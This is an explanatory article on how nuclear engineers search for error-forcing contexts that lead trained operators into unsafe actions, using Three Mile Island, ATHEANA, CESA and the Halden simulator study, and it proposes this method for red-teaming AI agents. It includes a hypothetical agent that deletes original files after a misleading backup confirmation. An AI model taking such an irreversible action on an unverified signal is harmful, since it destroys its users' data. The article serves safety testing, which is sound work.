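# Searching Systematically for Contexts That Push AI Agents into Unsafe Actions

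## What is an error-forcing context?

An error-forcing context is a combination of circumstances that makes a trained operator much more likely to do the wrong thing. The term comes from nuclear safety. In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), a method for finding such combinations before they cause an accident.

A similar problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as files, databases, browsers or email, over many steps. An agent that behaves well in one situation may delete the wrong records in another. Developers and outside testers look for such failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. The name goes back to Prussian war games of the early 19th century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In *Red Teaming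 AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the practice from those games through cybersecurity to AI, and argue that AI red teams mostly test the model and neglect the larger system in which it works.

That complaint matters for agents because much of what determines an agent's next action lies outside the model. The agent's context is everything that surrounds the choice of an action: the state of the system, the information shown, the instructions, goals and pressures, and the other parties involved. The stakes are also rising because agents increasingly have access to sensitive information, as Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026) notes.

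### Putting numbers on human failure

Nuclear engineers encountered the question of context while trying to calculate the risk of an accident, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the steps. Analysts choose an outcome to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree shows the ways the plant could respond, and fault trees show which combinations of failed parts would make each safety system fail. Analysts then multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in a damaged core, which gives the frequency of core damage.

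Some of those branches depend on people, such as whether the crew starts a pump in time. Human reliability analysis supplies these branches by identifying the human failures that matter in a technical system and estimating their probability. Chang (2024), describing the NRC's current tools, calls the qualitative part of this analysis mature, while work on estimating probabilities continues.

ATHEANA came out of dissatisfaction with how the early methods treated the human branches. *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review of A Technique for Human Event Analysis*, by Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, who developed ATHEANA, says that most of these methods assumed, usually without stating it, that a crew has one constant and fairly low chance of failing in any given accident scenario. It grants that a few little-used methods had gone further. ATHEANA's developers thought instead that the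 failures that matter most happen in particular contexts that make failure very likely.

The evidence for this premise came from reviews of real accidents. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) concludes that when highly trained people with detailed procedures cause serious damage, it is usually because they have met a situation that their training and procedures do not fit, and seldom because of a random slip such as skipping a step. The plant may be behaving outside its design range, often because more than one piece of equipment has failed, and the crew may not understand the behaviour. At the same time, instruments may give no clear sign of the trouble, or a false one, and the written procedures may assume a different course of events. People in that position tend to act sensibly given what they believe about the plant, but those beliefs are wrong.

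### Three Mile Island

The standard illustration is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, one of the plant's two reactors was running at 97% power when it lost the feedwater that its steam generators need to carry heat away from the core. The reactor shut itself down. Emergency feedwater should have taken over, but it was blocked by closed valves, which had probably been left that way after maintenance 42 hours earlier. Tags on the control panel hid the indicators that would have shown the valves were closed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, so cooling water poured out as steam.

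The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* reconstructs what the crew saw from the control room. The valve's indicator showed the position that the control system had demanded, "closed", rather than the valve's actual position. A high temperature in the discharge pipe should have revealed the leak, but the operators discounted the reading because the valve had a history of leaking. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, falls in an ordinary small leak. This leak was at the top of the pressurizer, and the level rose.

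A rising level suggested too much water. The operators had come from the Navy's nuclear programme, where they had learned to fear "going solid", which happens when the pressurizer fills completely, its steam bubble vanishes, and operators lose control of the pressure. The plant's procedures limited the level to 400 inches, and the gauge read 363 and was rising. So about five minutes into the accident, the operators cut the emergency injection of cooling water almost to nothing.

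This action ruined the reactor. With little water going in and steam still escaping, the water level around the core dropped, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* (2022) reports that the core overheated and partially melted. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, but according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience for the utility if the operators had left the injection pumps running.

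In November 1999, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC, pressed the developers on how far one accident supports a general premise. In the transcript, the committee's *Human Factors* (1999), Thomas Kress calls Three Mile Island "one data point". The developers answered that there had been other, less serious events. One of those in the NRC's collection looks very similar to Three Mile Island. At the Crystal River 3 reactor in December 1991, a spray valve failed partly open while its indicator showed it closed. Pressure fell, and the operators, who could not find the cause, bypassed the emergency safety systems for six minutes. Supervisors had them undo the bypass, and the plant came to no comparable harm.

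A harder problem is that anyone who studies only accidents will find bad contexts behind them but learn little about the crews who faced equally bad contexts and coped. Studying more accidents of the same kind would not solve this. Robert Seale, another member, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards meeting that for each Three Mile Island one could probably find a dozen cases in which people went wrong, noticed and recovered. So although the accident record is good evidence that misleading contexts can defeat trained people, it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

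### The vocabulary

An *unsafe action* is an action wrongly taken, or wrongly omitted, that leaves the system less safe. Cutting the injection at Three Mile Island was an error of commission; failing to start a pump that the plant needed would be an error of omission. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 1999 meeting, disliked the phrase, since a crew that acts rationally on what it knows learns only afterwards that the action was unsafe. He had a point, but the label concerns the effect of an action and carries no blame. It transfers easily to AI agents. Suppose an agent orders a backup, receives the reply "backup requested", and deletes the original files although the backup has in fact failed. The deletion is an unsafe action, however reasonable it looked. (The reply has the same defect as the valve indicator: it confirms the demand and not the result.)

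A *performance-shaping factor* is something that affects how well the operator or agent performs, such as procedures, training, time or the display of information. Analysts have never agreed on a single list. The NRC's later methodology, IDHEAS-G (2021), uses a slightly different name for these factors and sorts 20 of them into four groups: the environment and situation, the system, the personnel and the task. They include staffing, noise, mental fatigue and the reliability of information.

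The *nominal scenario* is the expected course of events, where analysts start their search. It includes assumptions that are easy to overlook. For a loss of feedwater, for example, the analyst will typically assume that the pumps fail completely and all at once, that the instruments work, and that crews differ little from one another. A *deviation scenario* is a plausible departure from the nominal scenario that could mislead or overload the operator or agent. In an example from the NRC's guide, a backup pump runs at reduced capacity before it fails, so the crew passes the step in the procedure at which it would have switched to another way of cooling the core, and must later realise that it has to go back.

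An *error-forcing context* is a combination of conditions and performance-shaping factors that makes an unsafe action much more likely. For a power plant, the conditions are physical, such as which valves are open, what the pressure is, and which instruments have failed. The combination is essential. When one reviewer suggested tables giving the separate effect of each factor, Forester and colleagues replied that this was at odds with the method, because the analyst wants to know which plant conditions and which weaknesses in displays or procedures must *coincide* to make a crew believe the wrong action is right. At Three Mile Island, a crew without the Navy's fear of going solid might have left the pumps alone, and so might the same crew with an accurate valve indicator.

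The word "forcing" is too strong. At the November meeting, Apostolakis called the term a "misnomer" and mentioned "error-producing" as an alternative, and the staff agreed that the probability of error in such a context need not be one. The full committee took up the complaint in a December letter on the method's technical report, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1999) had found a passage in which an error-forcing context could be so weak that it did not make error more likely at all. It called the term misleading in some situations and asked for a clearer one. The NRC kept the term, so "forcing" has to mean "making more likely", by an amount that depends on the context.

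### What a rare context adds to the risk

This is where the probabilities come in. The chance that the crew fails, in a given accident scenario, is a sum over all the contexts in which the scenario could unfold:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i} P(\text{context}_i)\times P(\text{unsafe action}\mid \text{context}_i)$$

The first factor is the probability that the context occurs, given the scenario, and the second is the probability of the unsafe action in that context. The sum includes the nominal context, and the contexts must not overlap. If more than one unsafe action could cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities within each context.

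The NRC's guide illustrates this with "feed and bleed", an emergency way of cooling the core when the steam generators cannot. The crew pumps water in and lets it out through relief valves. They can fail to start the procedure or stop it too early. In the guide's example, which uses invented numbers, the scenario unfolds nominally 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the context is more difficult, for example because unrelated equipment failures set off alarms that distract the crew.

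| Context | Share of cases | Fails to start | Stops too early | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00909 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01100 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.02009 |

The crew fails about 2% of the time overall. The difficult context occurs in only one case in ten but accounts for about 55% of the failures. An analyst who looked only at the nominal context would have estimated a failure rate of 1%.

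In a second, more lopsided example from the guide, the nominal analysis yields a crew error rate of 0.005 and an accident frequency of 5 in 100 million per year. The search then finds a context that combines distracting alarms, which occur in half of such events, with an unusually slow and methodical crew, which is on shift a quarter of the time. The two occur together in one event out of eight. If the crew fails 30% of the time under those conditions, this context alone contributes 37.5 in 100 million per year, about seven times the nominal figure. Neither condition reflects a fault in anyone, and a methodical crew is presumably desirable on most shifts.

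The formula also limits how much a rare context can add to the overall error rate. In the feed-and-bleed example, the nominal error rate is about 1%. A context that arose in one case out of a hundred would have to make failure certain to contribute as much as the other ninety-nine cases combined. One that arose in one case out of ten thousand would hardly affect the total, even if the crew always failed in it. The NRC therefore says the method has an advantage only if it finds error-forcing contexts that are not too unlikely. But a very rare context can still deserve attention if the harm in it would be extreme, because risk depends on consequences as well as frequency.

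### Three separate tasks

Each term in the sum has two factors, but estimating it involves three tasks: finding the bad context, establishing how often it occurs, and establishing how often the operator or agent fails in it. A context that nobody finds is left out of the sum. Success at one task does not bring success at the others. The study of Three Mile Island identified an error-forcing context in great detail, but nobody could have calculated from that study alone how often such a context arises or what fraction of crews would have cut the injection.

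How hard each task is also differs between people and machines. At a nuclear plant, records of equipment failures help to show how often a physical condition occurs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted that estimating this was feasible, but thought the probabilities of performance-shaping factors much harder to evaluate. ATHEANA relies largely on expert judgment to estimate how often a crew fails in a given context, since nobody can put hundreds of crews through the same emergency. This last task looks easier with an AI agent, because a tester can run the agent in the same simulated context a thousand times and count the failures. Estimating how often the context occurs may well be harder. That depends on the operating distribution, which is the mix of contexts that an agent meets in real use. Building a context by hand doesn't show a tester how often users will create it.

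A red team that makes an agent delete the wrong files has found a bad context, and with enough repeated runs it can estimate the failure rate in that context. It still cannot tell the agent's owner how much risk that context poses, or how many comparable contexts remain unidentified. Nuclear analysts have a structured search for the contexts that matter. Can that search guide the red-teaming of AI agents, and what could a tester then justifiably claim about untested contexts?

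## How do nuclear analysts search for such contexts?

Analysts who use ATHEANA start from an accident scenario in the plant's risk assessment and look for ways it could unfold differently and mislead the crew. The NRC's 2007 user's guide divides the work into nine steps, which analysts work through in two passes. On the first pass, they skip Step 6, the search for deviations, and estimate how often crews would fail if events took their expected course. On the second, they carry out Step 6 and then repeat Steps 7 and 8 for each troublesome deviation they find.

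A human reliability analyst leads the team. The NRC recommends that it also include a risk analyst, an instructor who trains operators on the plant simulator, a senior reactor operator, a specialist in how heat and water behave in the reactor and, if possible, the people responsible for the emergency procedures. The two analysts can do much of the work alone and call in the others at critical points.

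### Setting up the search: Steps 1 to 4

In Step 1, the analysts turn a vague worry into a question that a risk analysis can answer. For example, when someone asks how safety would suffer if crews trained on an emergency procedure every three years instead of every year, the analysts ask how much less reliably crews would carry out that procedure. In Step 2, they decide which operating modes, initiating events and equipment to include. If small leaks account for nearly all of the risk at issue, they may leave out larger leaks.

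In Step 3, analysts describe the nominal scenario as the operators would experience it. The description covers the state of the plant beforehand, the event that starts the accident, the order and timing of later failures, and the readings the control room would show at each stage. Analysts also record their assumptions, which are useful in Step 6 because any of them could turn out to be false.

In Step 4 the analysts decide which human failures to study. They distinguish a human failure event, which is the loss of some plant function as the risk model represents it, from the unsafe actions that could cause it. The distinctions between unsafe actions can be very fine. If an operator turns a pump's switch to "off", an automatic signal may start the pump again, but if the operator pulls the switch into its locked position, the pump stays off until somebody releases the switch.

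### Errors of commission

In Step 4, analysts must also consider harmful acts, called errors of commission, as well as omissions. Reer (2008), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, says that such an error results in a component, system or function failing or becoming unavailable because of something a person did. Parry, Wreathall and colleagues, in *A Process for Application of ATHEANA*, list the usual ways this happens after an accident has begun. Operators turn off running equipment, bypass the signals that would start equipment automatically, defeat the interlocks that protect it, or use up or divert a resource such as water. Starting something that should have stayed off is less common in the studies Reer surveyed.

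Risk assessments have traditionally covered omissions much better than actions the crew should not take. Procedures list the required actions, so an analyst can ask what would happen if the crew skipped each one. There is no comparable list of actions to avoid, since operators could in principle touch any control at any time.

Parry and colleagues made the problem manageable by considering only actions that a crew would take for a reason, even if the reason was mistaken. They assumed that operators follow rules, some written and some not, and that an unsafe action results from applying a rule where it does not fit. The analyst can then work backwards from the action. Suppose the action is shutting off the emergency injection of cooling water too early:

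1. The analyst looks for rules that would justify it. The written procedures contain criteria for ending injection. Unwritten rules could have the same effect, such as avoiding a solid pressurizer, stopping an injection that a false signal has started, or protecting a pump that has set off a trouble alarm.
2. The analyst identifies the readings that tell operators whether the rule applies. For the written criteria these include the pressure and level in the pressurizer and the margin by which the cooling water is below boiling.
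3. The analyst asks how those readings, or the operators' interpretation of them, could make the rule appear to apply when it does not.
4. The analyst asks why the crew would not discover the mistake in time.
5. The conditions found in the third and fourth steps together form a candidate error-forcing context.

Three Mile Island fits this pattern closely. The rule was to avoid going solid, and the misleading reading was the rising water level. But the search covers only reasoned actions, so it will miss any harmful actions that operators take for no reason an analyst could reconstruct.

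### Looking for weak points: Step 5

Before looking for deviations, analysts list the factors that could make a deviation dangerous. The NRC gives them a checklist of 16 performance-shaping factors, including training, procedures, instruments, staffing, special tools and physical fitness. Usually only a few matter much in a given scenario, and analysts can add others.

Nuclear analysts begin by dividing the scenario into phases, because the crew is more vulnerable in some phases than in others. After a loss of feedwater, operators spend about the first two minutes checking that automatic systems have responded, then up to an hour stabilising the plant. In a very large leak, the initial events are over before operators recognise what is happening.

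Analysts next examine the written procedures. The NRC suggests drawing them as flowcharts and marking every point where the crew must make a decision. At each point, the analysts note whether the instructions are ambiguous and how serious taking the wrong branch would be. They also look for double negatives, calculations that operators must do in a hurry, and steps that rely on memory. Some gaps are harder to see. For example, a procedure may tell the crew to check a condition once, but not to return to that step if the condition changes later.

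Unwritten rules are harder to collect, so analysts interview operators and trainers and watch crews on the simulator. Many of these rules are good practice, such as stopping a pump that has lost its oil pressure. Others are what the guide calls folklore, including the beliefs that a good operator always acts before the automatic systems do and that several failures in one system are impossible. Some rules are local and concern particular instruments. For example, staff learn to ignore a gauge that often sticks, which is sensible most of the time but means they will also dismiss it when it is correct. The operators at Three Mile Island discounted the discharge-pipe temperature for much the same reason.

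Analysts also look for habits of thought. People under pressure tend to interpret a new situation as one they have met recently or often, or as one it superficially resembles. The effect of a recent event usually fades, so the NRC asks analysts to concentrate on ingrained expectations, which training can create. If an accident always develops the same way on the simulator, crews are likely to expect it to develop that way in the plant.

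Finally, crews differ in how they work together. Analysts ask whether the shift supervisor lets others speak first at meetings, whether crew members may act independently, and whether someone who is asked for a reading reports the value or just answers "yes". Few of these habits are good or bad in themselves. Independent action saves time but can let a mistake go unnoticed, while a slow and methodical crew makes fewer mistakes but may run out of time. Analysts therefore record even differences that are harmless in the nominal scenario, because they could matter in a faster accident.

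### Generating deviations: Step 6

Step 6 is the part of ATHEANA that most distinguishes it from other methods. Analysts look for two sorts of deviation: differences in how the plant behaves, and differences in who is on shift and how they work. For the plant, they use a list of guide words similar to the one that chemical engineers use in hazard and operability studies. Each guide word prompts a "what if" question about the nominal scenario, as in these examples from the guide:

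| Guide word | What if… |
|---|---|
| No, not | the expected automatic injection did not start? |
| More, greater, larger | the breach were somewhat larger? |
| Less, smaller | the one working injection train delivered less water than expected? |
| Early, late, never | injection failed later, for instance because its room overheated? |
| Quicker, slower | the reactor vessel lost pressure much more slowly? |
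| Shorter, longer | the batteries ran down sooner? |
| Part of, partial | the stuck-open valve were only partly open? |
| In addition, as well as | unrelated equipment also failed and set off alarms? |
| Reversed | the stuck-open valve suddenly closed by itself? |
| Repeated | the relief valve opened a second time? |

Analysts apply the words to the initiating event and then to the later course of the scenario. Suppose the nominal scenario begins with a sudden and complete loss of main feedwater. Applying "partial" to that event gives a gradual decline, which may make it less obvious when the emergency has begun. Applying "less" to the later failure of the backup pumps could give a minor fault that looks easy to repair. The crew might then expect the pumps back at any moment and put off feed and bleed until it is too late. The belief that success is imminent is on the guide's list of informal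 reasons for unsafe actions, so analysts should already be alert to this possibility from Step 5.

Analysts consider the guide words together with the weak points from Step 5, because applying all ten groups of words to every event in a long scenario would raise a very large number of questions, most of them pointless. For example, suppose a procedure does not send the crew back to an earlier step. "Slower" is then a promising word, because in a slower accident the crew may pass that step before the condition it concerns arises. Because the words overlap, the same deviation may come up more than once. The NRC accepts this duplication because it makes analysts less likely to miss an important set of conditions.

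The guide words change the scenario, but they do not show whether the change would trouble a crew. For that, the analysts have a table of 14 features that make situations hard to handle, based on work by the researchers Woods, Roth, Mumaw and their colleagues. Among them are:

- *garden paths*, in which strong but incorrect early evidence points to a simple problem, and the operators may not notice the correct symptoms when these appear later;
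- *missing information*, for example because a sensor has failed or nobody is in a position to report;
- *misleading information*, such as a report that is out of date or has come through several people;
- *impasses*, in which the crew cannot easily proceed, perhaps because the procedure no longer matches the plant or because the staff it assumes are not available;
- *double binds*, in which every available choice has something wrong with it;
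- *late changes of plan*, in which the crew has to abandon a prepared plan near the end and loses sight of the whole.

A companion table applies the same thinking to individual readings. It covers whether a small change could go unnoticed and whether a rapid one could look like an instrument fault. Operators who have already settled on an explanation may dismiss a late reading as "instrument error".

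To find the second sort of deviation, analysts return to the factors in Step 5 that vary with the people on duty. For example, fewer staff may be available at night, and some crews are slower than others. They then combine these human differences with the physical ones, because a combination may be dangerous even if neither part is dangerous alone.

The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000), the fuller version of the method, describes separate searches covering the operators' rules, the operators' tendencies and the dependencies between support systems. By Reer's count, it devotes about 70 pages to finding error-forcing contexts. The simpler 2007 guide covers rules and tendencies in Step 5, which leaves a single search in Step 6.

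### Deciding which deviations to keep

The analysts then screen the deviations. They keep a deviation only if it is still a version of the scenario under study, since otherwise it belongs in another part of the risk model. It must also be likely enough to matter and make the unsafe action much more likely than in the nominal scenario. Finally, it must be difficult to recover from, because a mistake that the crew will soon notice and correct adds little risk. The NRC therefore advises analysts to consider recovery, formally Step 7, during screening.

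Screening can go wrong if it leaves too few contexts. Reer discusses an analysis, from the 2000 version of ATHEANA, of crews that wrongly reduce or stop the flow of feedwater to the steam generators. The analysts kept only one context for this error, in which the crew is worried about cooling the reactor too much (probability 0.1) and several level gauges fail within the first half hour (probability one in a million). This context therefore arises in one case out of ten million. Even though the analysts assumed that crews would fail half the time in it, the estimated probability of the error was only 5 in 100 million.

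Taken at face value, this means the chance of the error is negligible in the other 99.99999% of cases. Reer thinks an analyst would find this hard to defend before a regulator, because operators at the Trojan and Davis-Besse plants had degraded the same kind of cooling while level instruments were available. The context that the search found was certainly bad, but it was a mistake to treat it as the only one.

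A trial of ATHEANA on a Japanese reactor design produced a more useful result. The unsafe action was closing a relief valve during feed and bleed, and the context was the failure of one of three level gauges on a steam generator. The analysts estimated the probability of that context at about 8.8% and assumed that crews in it would make the error half the time, which gives 4.4% before any chance of recovery. A British assessment that used an older method and did not model the misleading gauge had given 2% for ending feed and bleed too early. The plants and methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but Reer concludes that analysts cannot neglect this context.

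ATHEANA's sum has no term for contexts that nobody thinks of. The French method MERMOS, which Reer also reviews, adds a fixed amount to every estimate to cover failures that "cannot even be imagined". This amount is between 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 10,000 and comes from expert judgment. The French analysts thus at least state how much they think they have missed, although Reer observes that the value of such a remainder is hard to justify, easy as it is to postulate one.

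### The stuck-open dump valve

In an example from the NRC's guide, a plant condition combines with a human difference. A dump valve, which releases steam from a steam generator into the open air, sticks open. The escaping steam carries away heat and cools the reactor too quickly, so the crew has 30 minutes to isolate the valve, which requires someone to cross a roof.

In the nominal scenario, the roof is clear and the crew works at an ordinary pace. Analysts use guide words such as "slower" and the inventory from Step 5 to identify two possible differences. The roof is icy for about 25% of the year, which delays the person who has to cross it. About 20% of the time, the crew on shift is methodical and takes longer to reach the relevant step in the procedure. NRC analysts had seen a similar delay on a simulator, where a methodical crew reached the relevant steps too late in a fast-moving accident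 of the same type.

The weather presumably doesn't affect which crew is on duty, so the analyst can multiply 0.25 by 0.20 to find that the combined deviation occurs in 5% of cases. The shares of the other combinations are calculated the same way. The times in the last column are invented. They assume that an ordinary crew takes 10 minutes to reach the step and a methodical one 18, and that isolating the valve then takes 8 minutes if the roof is clear and 15 if it is icy.

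| Roof | Crew | Share of cases | Illustrative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ordinary | 60% | 18 minutes |
| Clear | Methodical | 15% | 26 minutes |
| Icy | Ordinary | 20% | 25 minutes |
| Icy | Methodical | 5% | 33 minutes |

With these times, either delay alone is within the limit, but the two together exceed it. Analysts who tested the icy roof with an ordinary crew, or the methodical crew in summer, would have found nothing wrong.

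The table also shows that the analyst's choice of which contexts count as deviations matters a lot. If only the 5% counts, the "nominal" remainder includes the 35% of cases in which the crew has one of the two problems and only a few minutes to spare. Grouping them this way is acceptable if those crews nearly always finish in time. Otherwise, the two intermediate contexts need their own terms in the sum.

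### Recovery: Step 7

An unsafe action does harm only if nobody corrects it in time. In Step 7, the analysts ask what could alert the crew to the mistake and how long they would have to respond. The action may produce a warning, such as a new alarm or a reading that moves the wrong way. A colleague who was not involved in the decision may also notice the mistake.

Analysts cannot assume that a crew's chance of correcting a mistake is independent of the mistake itself, because a crew that has just done the wrong thing is probably confused about the state of the plant and may explain away new evidence as well. Parry and colleagues therefore include in the error-forcing context both the conditions that cause the error and those that prevent its correction. In the analyses Reer reviews, the estimated chance that a crew would fail to correct its error was often around one in ten. Reer also notes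 that in real events operators corrected a notable share of their errors of commission within 30 minutes.

In the dump-valve example, recovery offers little help because the methodical crew is short of time. The crew may understand that the valve is open, and more information would not get anyone across the roof faster.

### Estimating the probabilities: Steps 8 and 9

Analysts can often calculate how likely a context is from equipment records, weather data or shift rotas. The NRC relies on a panel of experts to estimate the probability that a crew fails in that context. The panel consists of the analysts and people who know the plant and its crews, such as operators, trainers and procedure specialists. The human reliability analyst usually facilitates, but a risk analyst who knows the plant well can be trained to do so.

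The facilitator gathers the panel in one room, if possible, and explains the context and the unsafe action in detail. The experts then present their evidence, discuss it and confirm that they all understand it the same way. Each expert gives a probability only after this discussion, with a range to express uncertainty. The guide provides calibration points to help people who are not used to thinking in probabilities. The panel then agrees on a joint estimate. After doing this for all the unsafe actions, it compares the estimates to see whether they make sense together.

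Many other methods use a formula that multiplies the probability of error by a fixed amount for each adverse factor. The NRC chose a panel because factors interact. For example, an icy roof hardly matters to a crew with plenty of time, and a fixed multiplier for ice would not reflect this. But outsiders cannot easily check the panel's reasoning, so the NRC insists on thorough documentation.

The panel is also open to bias, which the facilitator has to control for. The guide describes several biases that lead operators to misread a plant. People judge events by how easily they can recall similar ones, give too much weight to the first information they receive, and mistake a new case for a classic one that it resembles. The experts on the panel are presumably prone to the same biases. For example, a trainer may overestimate how often crews fail after seeing one fail last week, or underestimate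 it if they have never seen a crew fail.

In Step 9 the analysts put the results back into the plant's risk model. They can enter one combined probability for the human failure, or give each context and unsafe action its own branch. A single number is simpler, but separate branches show which context contributes most of the risk.

### Starting from the action: the Swiss method

Analysts using Commission Errors Search and Assessment (CESA), a method from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, look for errors of commission by starting with an action that is correct in some situations and searching for scenarios in which it would be harmful. For example, operators sometimes have to stop the injection pumps, so a CESA analyst might ask when stopping them would be dangerous. An ATHEANA analyst might instead start with a loss of feedwater and ask how it could develop so that the crew does something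 wrong.

Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, tested such a search at a Swiss nuclear plant. They first used the plant's procedures to catalogue the key actions that operators must take in response to plant events. They then examined combinations of actions and contexts to find situations in which a crew might wrongly take one of these actions. They used the plant's risk model to identify the most important systems, so they could concentrate on errors that would do serious damage.

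The study found plausible situations and made preliminary probability estimates for four of them. The estimate was about 0.006% for shutting off the emergency injection after a leak, and 1.2% for starting a reactor coolant pump when its cooling was degraded, which can make the pump's seals leak. The higher figure was mainly due to a potentially misleading emergency procedure and the crew's competing goal of preventing a steam bubble.

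Another of the four errors was throttling or stopping feedwater. The adverse context was a delayed failure of the auxiliary feedwater, which produced a misleading indication. ATHEANA's guide includes a very similar deviation, in which a backup pump runs for a while before it fails. It is mildly encouraging that two searches with opposite starting points led to nearly the same difficulty, although the analysts in both cases came from the same profession and knew the same accidents.

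CESA is easier to organise because it starts from a finite catalogue of actions that the analyst can work through. This starting point also creates blind spots. Reer warns users to pay attention to actions that are familiar to operators but do not appear in the procedures, and to errors that disable safety functions which the crew has to start by hand. ATHEANA's inventory of unwritten rules might catch some of the familiar actions, so the two methods look complementary.

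The Swiss group later added CESA-Q, a module for estimating probabilities. Podofillini and Dang explain its structure by noting that inappropriate decisions often result from very specific combinations of factors. This agrees with ATHEANA's premise and explains why neither group was satisfied with rating each factor separately.

### What the NRC's newer method keeps

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to work with the staff and outside parties towards a single model of human reliability, or at least guidance on when to use each model. This work eventually produced the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021). *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) turned it into a method for applied work.

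IDHEAS-G has four stages. Analysts first study the scenario, which includes writing an account of how it unfolds, identifying its context and choosing the human actions that matter. They then break these actions down into tasks and identify how people could fail at each one, through faulty detection, understanding, decisions, execution or coordination between teams. In the third stage, they estimate probabilities, relying more on data about human error than in ATHEANA and explicitly comparing the time available with the time required. Finally, they combine the results and examine, among other things, how one failure affects the next.

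The new methodology thus keeps the detailed scenario and the close attention to context. Unlike ATHEANA, which searches for deviations in Step 6, it has no separate stage for that search. The NRC also says that more research is needed on how to treat errors of commission and on the combined effect of several performance-shaping factors, both of which ATHEANA's developers had set out to address.

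## How well has the nuclear method worked?

The most direct evidence comes from a nuclear plant simulator in Halden, Norway, where 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated accidents in 2006. Thirteen teams of analysts, one of them using ATHEANA, tried to predict how the crews had performed without seeing the results. According to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), this was the first major study to compare the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA) directly with the behaviour of real crews.

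### What the crews did

Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in an easy version and a complex one. In the first accident, a tube inside a steam generator breaks and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew has to work out which of the three steam generators is leaking, isolate it, and then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the second accident, the steam generators lose their feedwater, and the crew has to start feed and bleed before the generators run dry.

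The experimenters made the complex versions harder mainly by hiding information. In the complex tube rupture, a steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube, which seemed to explain what was happening. The radiation readings that would have revealed the broken tube also failed. In the complex loss of feedwater, two of the three level gauges stuck slightly above 12%. Under the procedure, crews start feed and bleed when two levels fall below 12%, so a crew that trusted the gauges would never have started it.

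The table gives the number of crews that missed the study's criterion for each task. Simulator problems left only ten usable runs of the loss of feedwater.

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
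| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the first row, the NRC credits all 14 crews in its executive summary with isolating the leak in the easy version, but its detailed results show that one crew exceeded the time limit and four others came within two minutes of it. The limit was 20 minutes in the easy version and 25 in the complex one, so half the crews were too slow in the complex version even with five extra minutes. Every crew eventually found and isolated the leak in both versions. A "failure" here therefore means that a crew responded more slowly than the plant's trainers would expect, and the reactor could still be safe.

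The relief valve provides the cleanest comparison. During the complex tube rupture, crews opened this valve to lower the pressure and then ordered it to close, but it stayed slightly open. The leak was the same for every crew, but the indicator showed "open" for half of them and "closed" for the other half. All seven crews with the false indicator missed the five-minute deadline, and none of the others did. If seven crews would have missed it whatever the indicator showed, a random split would have put all of them in the "closed" group only once in 3,432 times. Three Mile Island had the same defect, but the short deadline made the result more extreme here, because clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the deadline had passed.

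The second and third rows are useful because so little changed between the easy and complex versions. In the easy version, four crews released steam so fast that they triggered an automatic system that closed the steam lines, and three of them did not immediately realise what had happened. In the complex version the steam lines had already closed, so crews could not make this mistake. Overall, crews did much worse at the tasks for which the experimenters had hidden the relevant information, and about as well as before at the others. Stress or general difficulty would presumably have made every task harder.

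One would expect this if error-forcing contexts exist. The older assumption of a constant, fairly low chance of failure does not fit crews who almost always succeed at a task in one set of conditions and fail half the time or more in another. But the experimenters chose the conditions to be difficult, and *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a later paper on the simulator studies, describes some of the scenarios as plausible but rare in reality. The results therefore show how often crews fail in certain bad contexts, but not how often those contexts arise. In the tube rupture, the experimenters also changed two things at once, so the results don't show how much of the delay was due to the missing radiation readings and how much to the broken steam pipe.

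### The same context, different crews

The complex loss of feedwater shows why ATHEANA combines plant conditions with human factors. Three crews started feed and bleed in time, but two did so more or less by accident, because they had let the reactor's pressure rise high enough to trigger a different rule for starting. Only one crew worked out that the gauges were wrong, and it had more time than the others because it had been slow to carry out an earlier step.

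Two more crews suspected the gauges but still started too late. In one, the operators doubted the readings but the shift supervisor disagreed. In the other, the supervisor shared the doubts, but the crew kept trying to restore feedwater with a pump too weak to deliver it. The remaining five did not notice the problem in time, even though two had the level trends on display. Crews practised this kind of accident only once every six years, and normally with working gauges.

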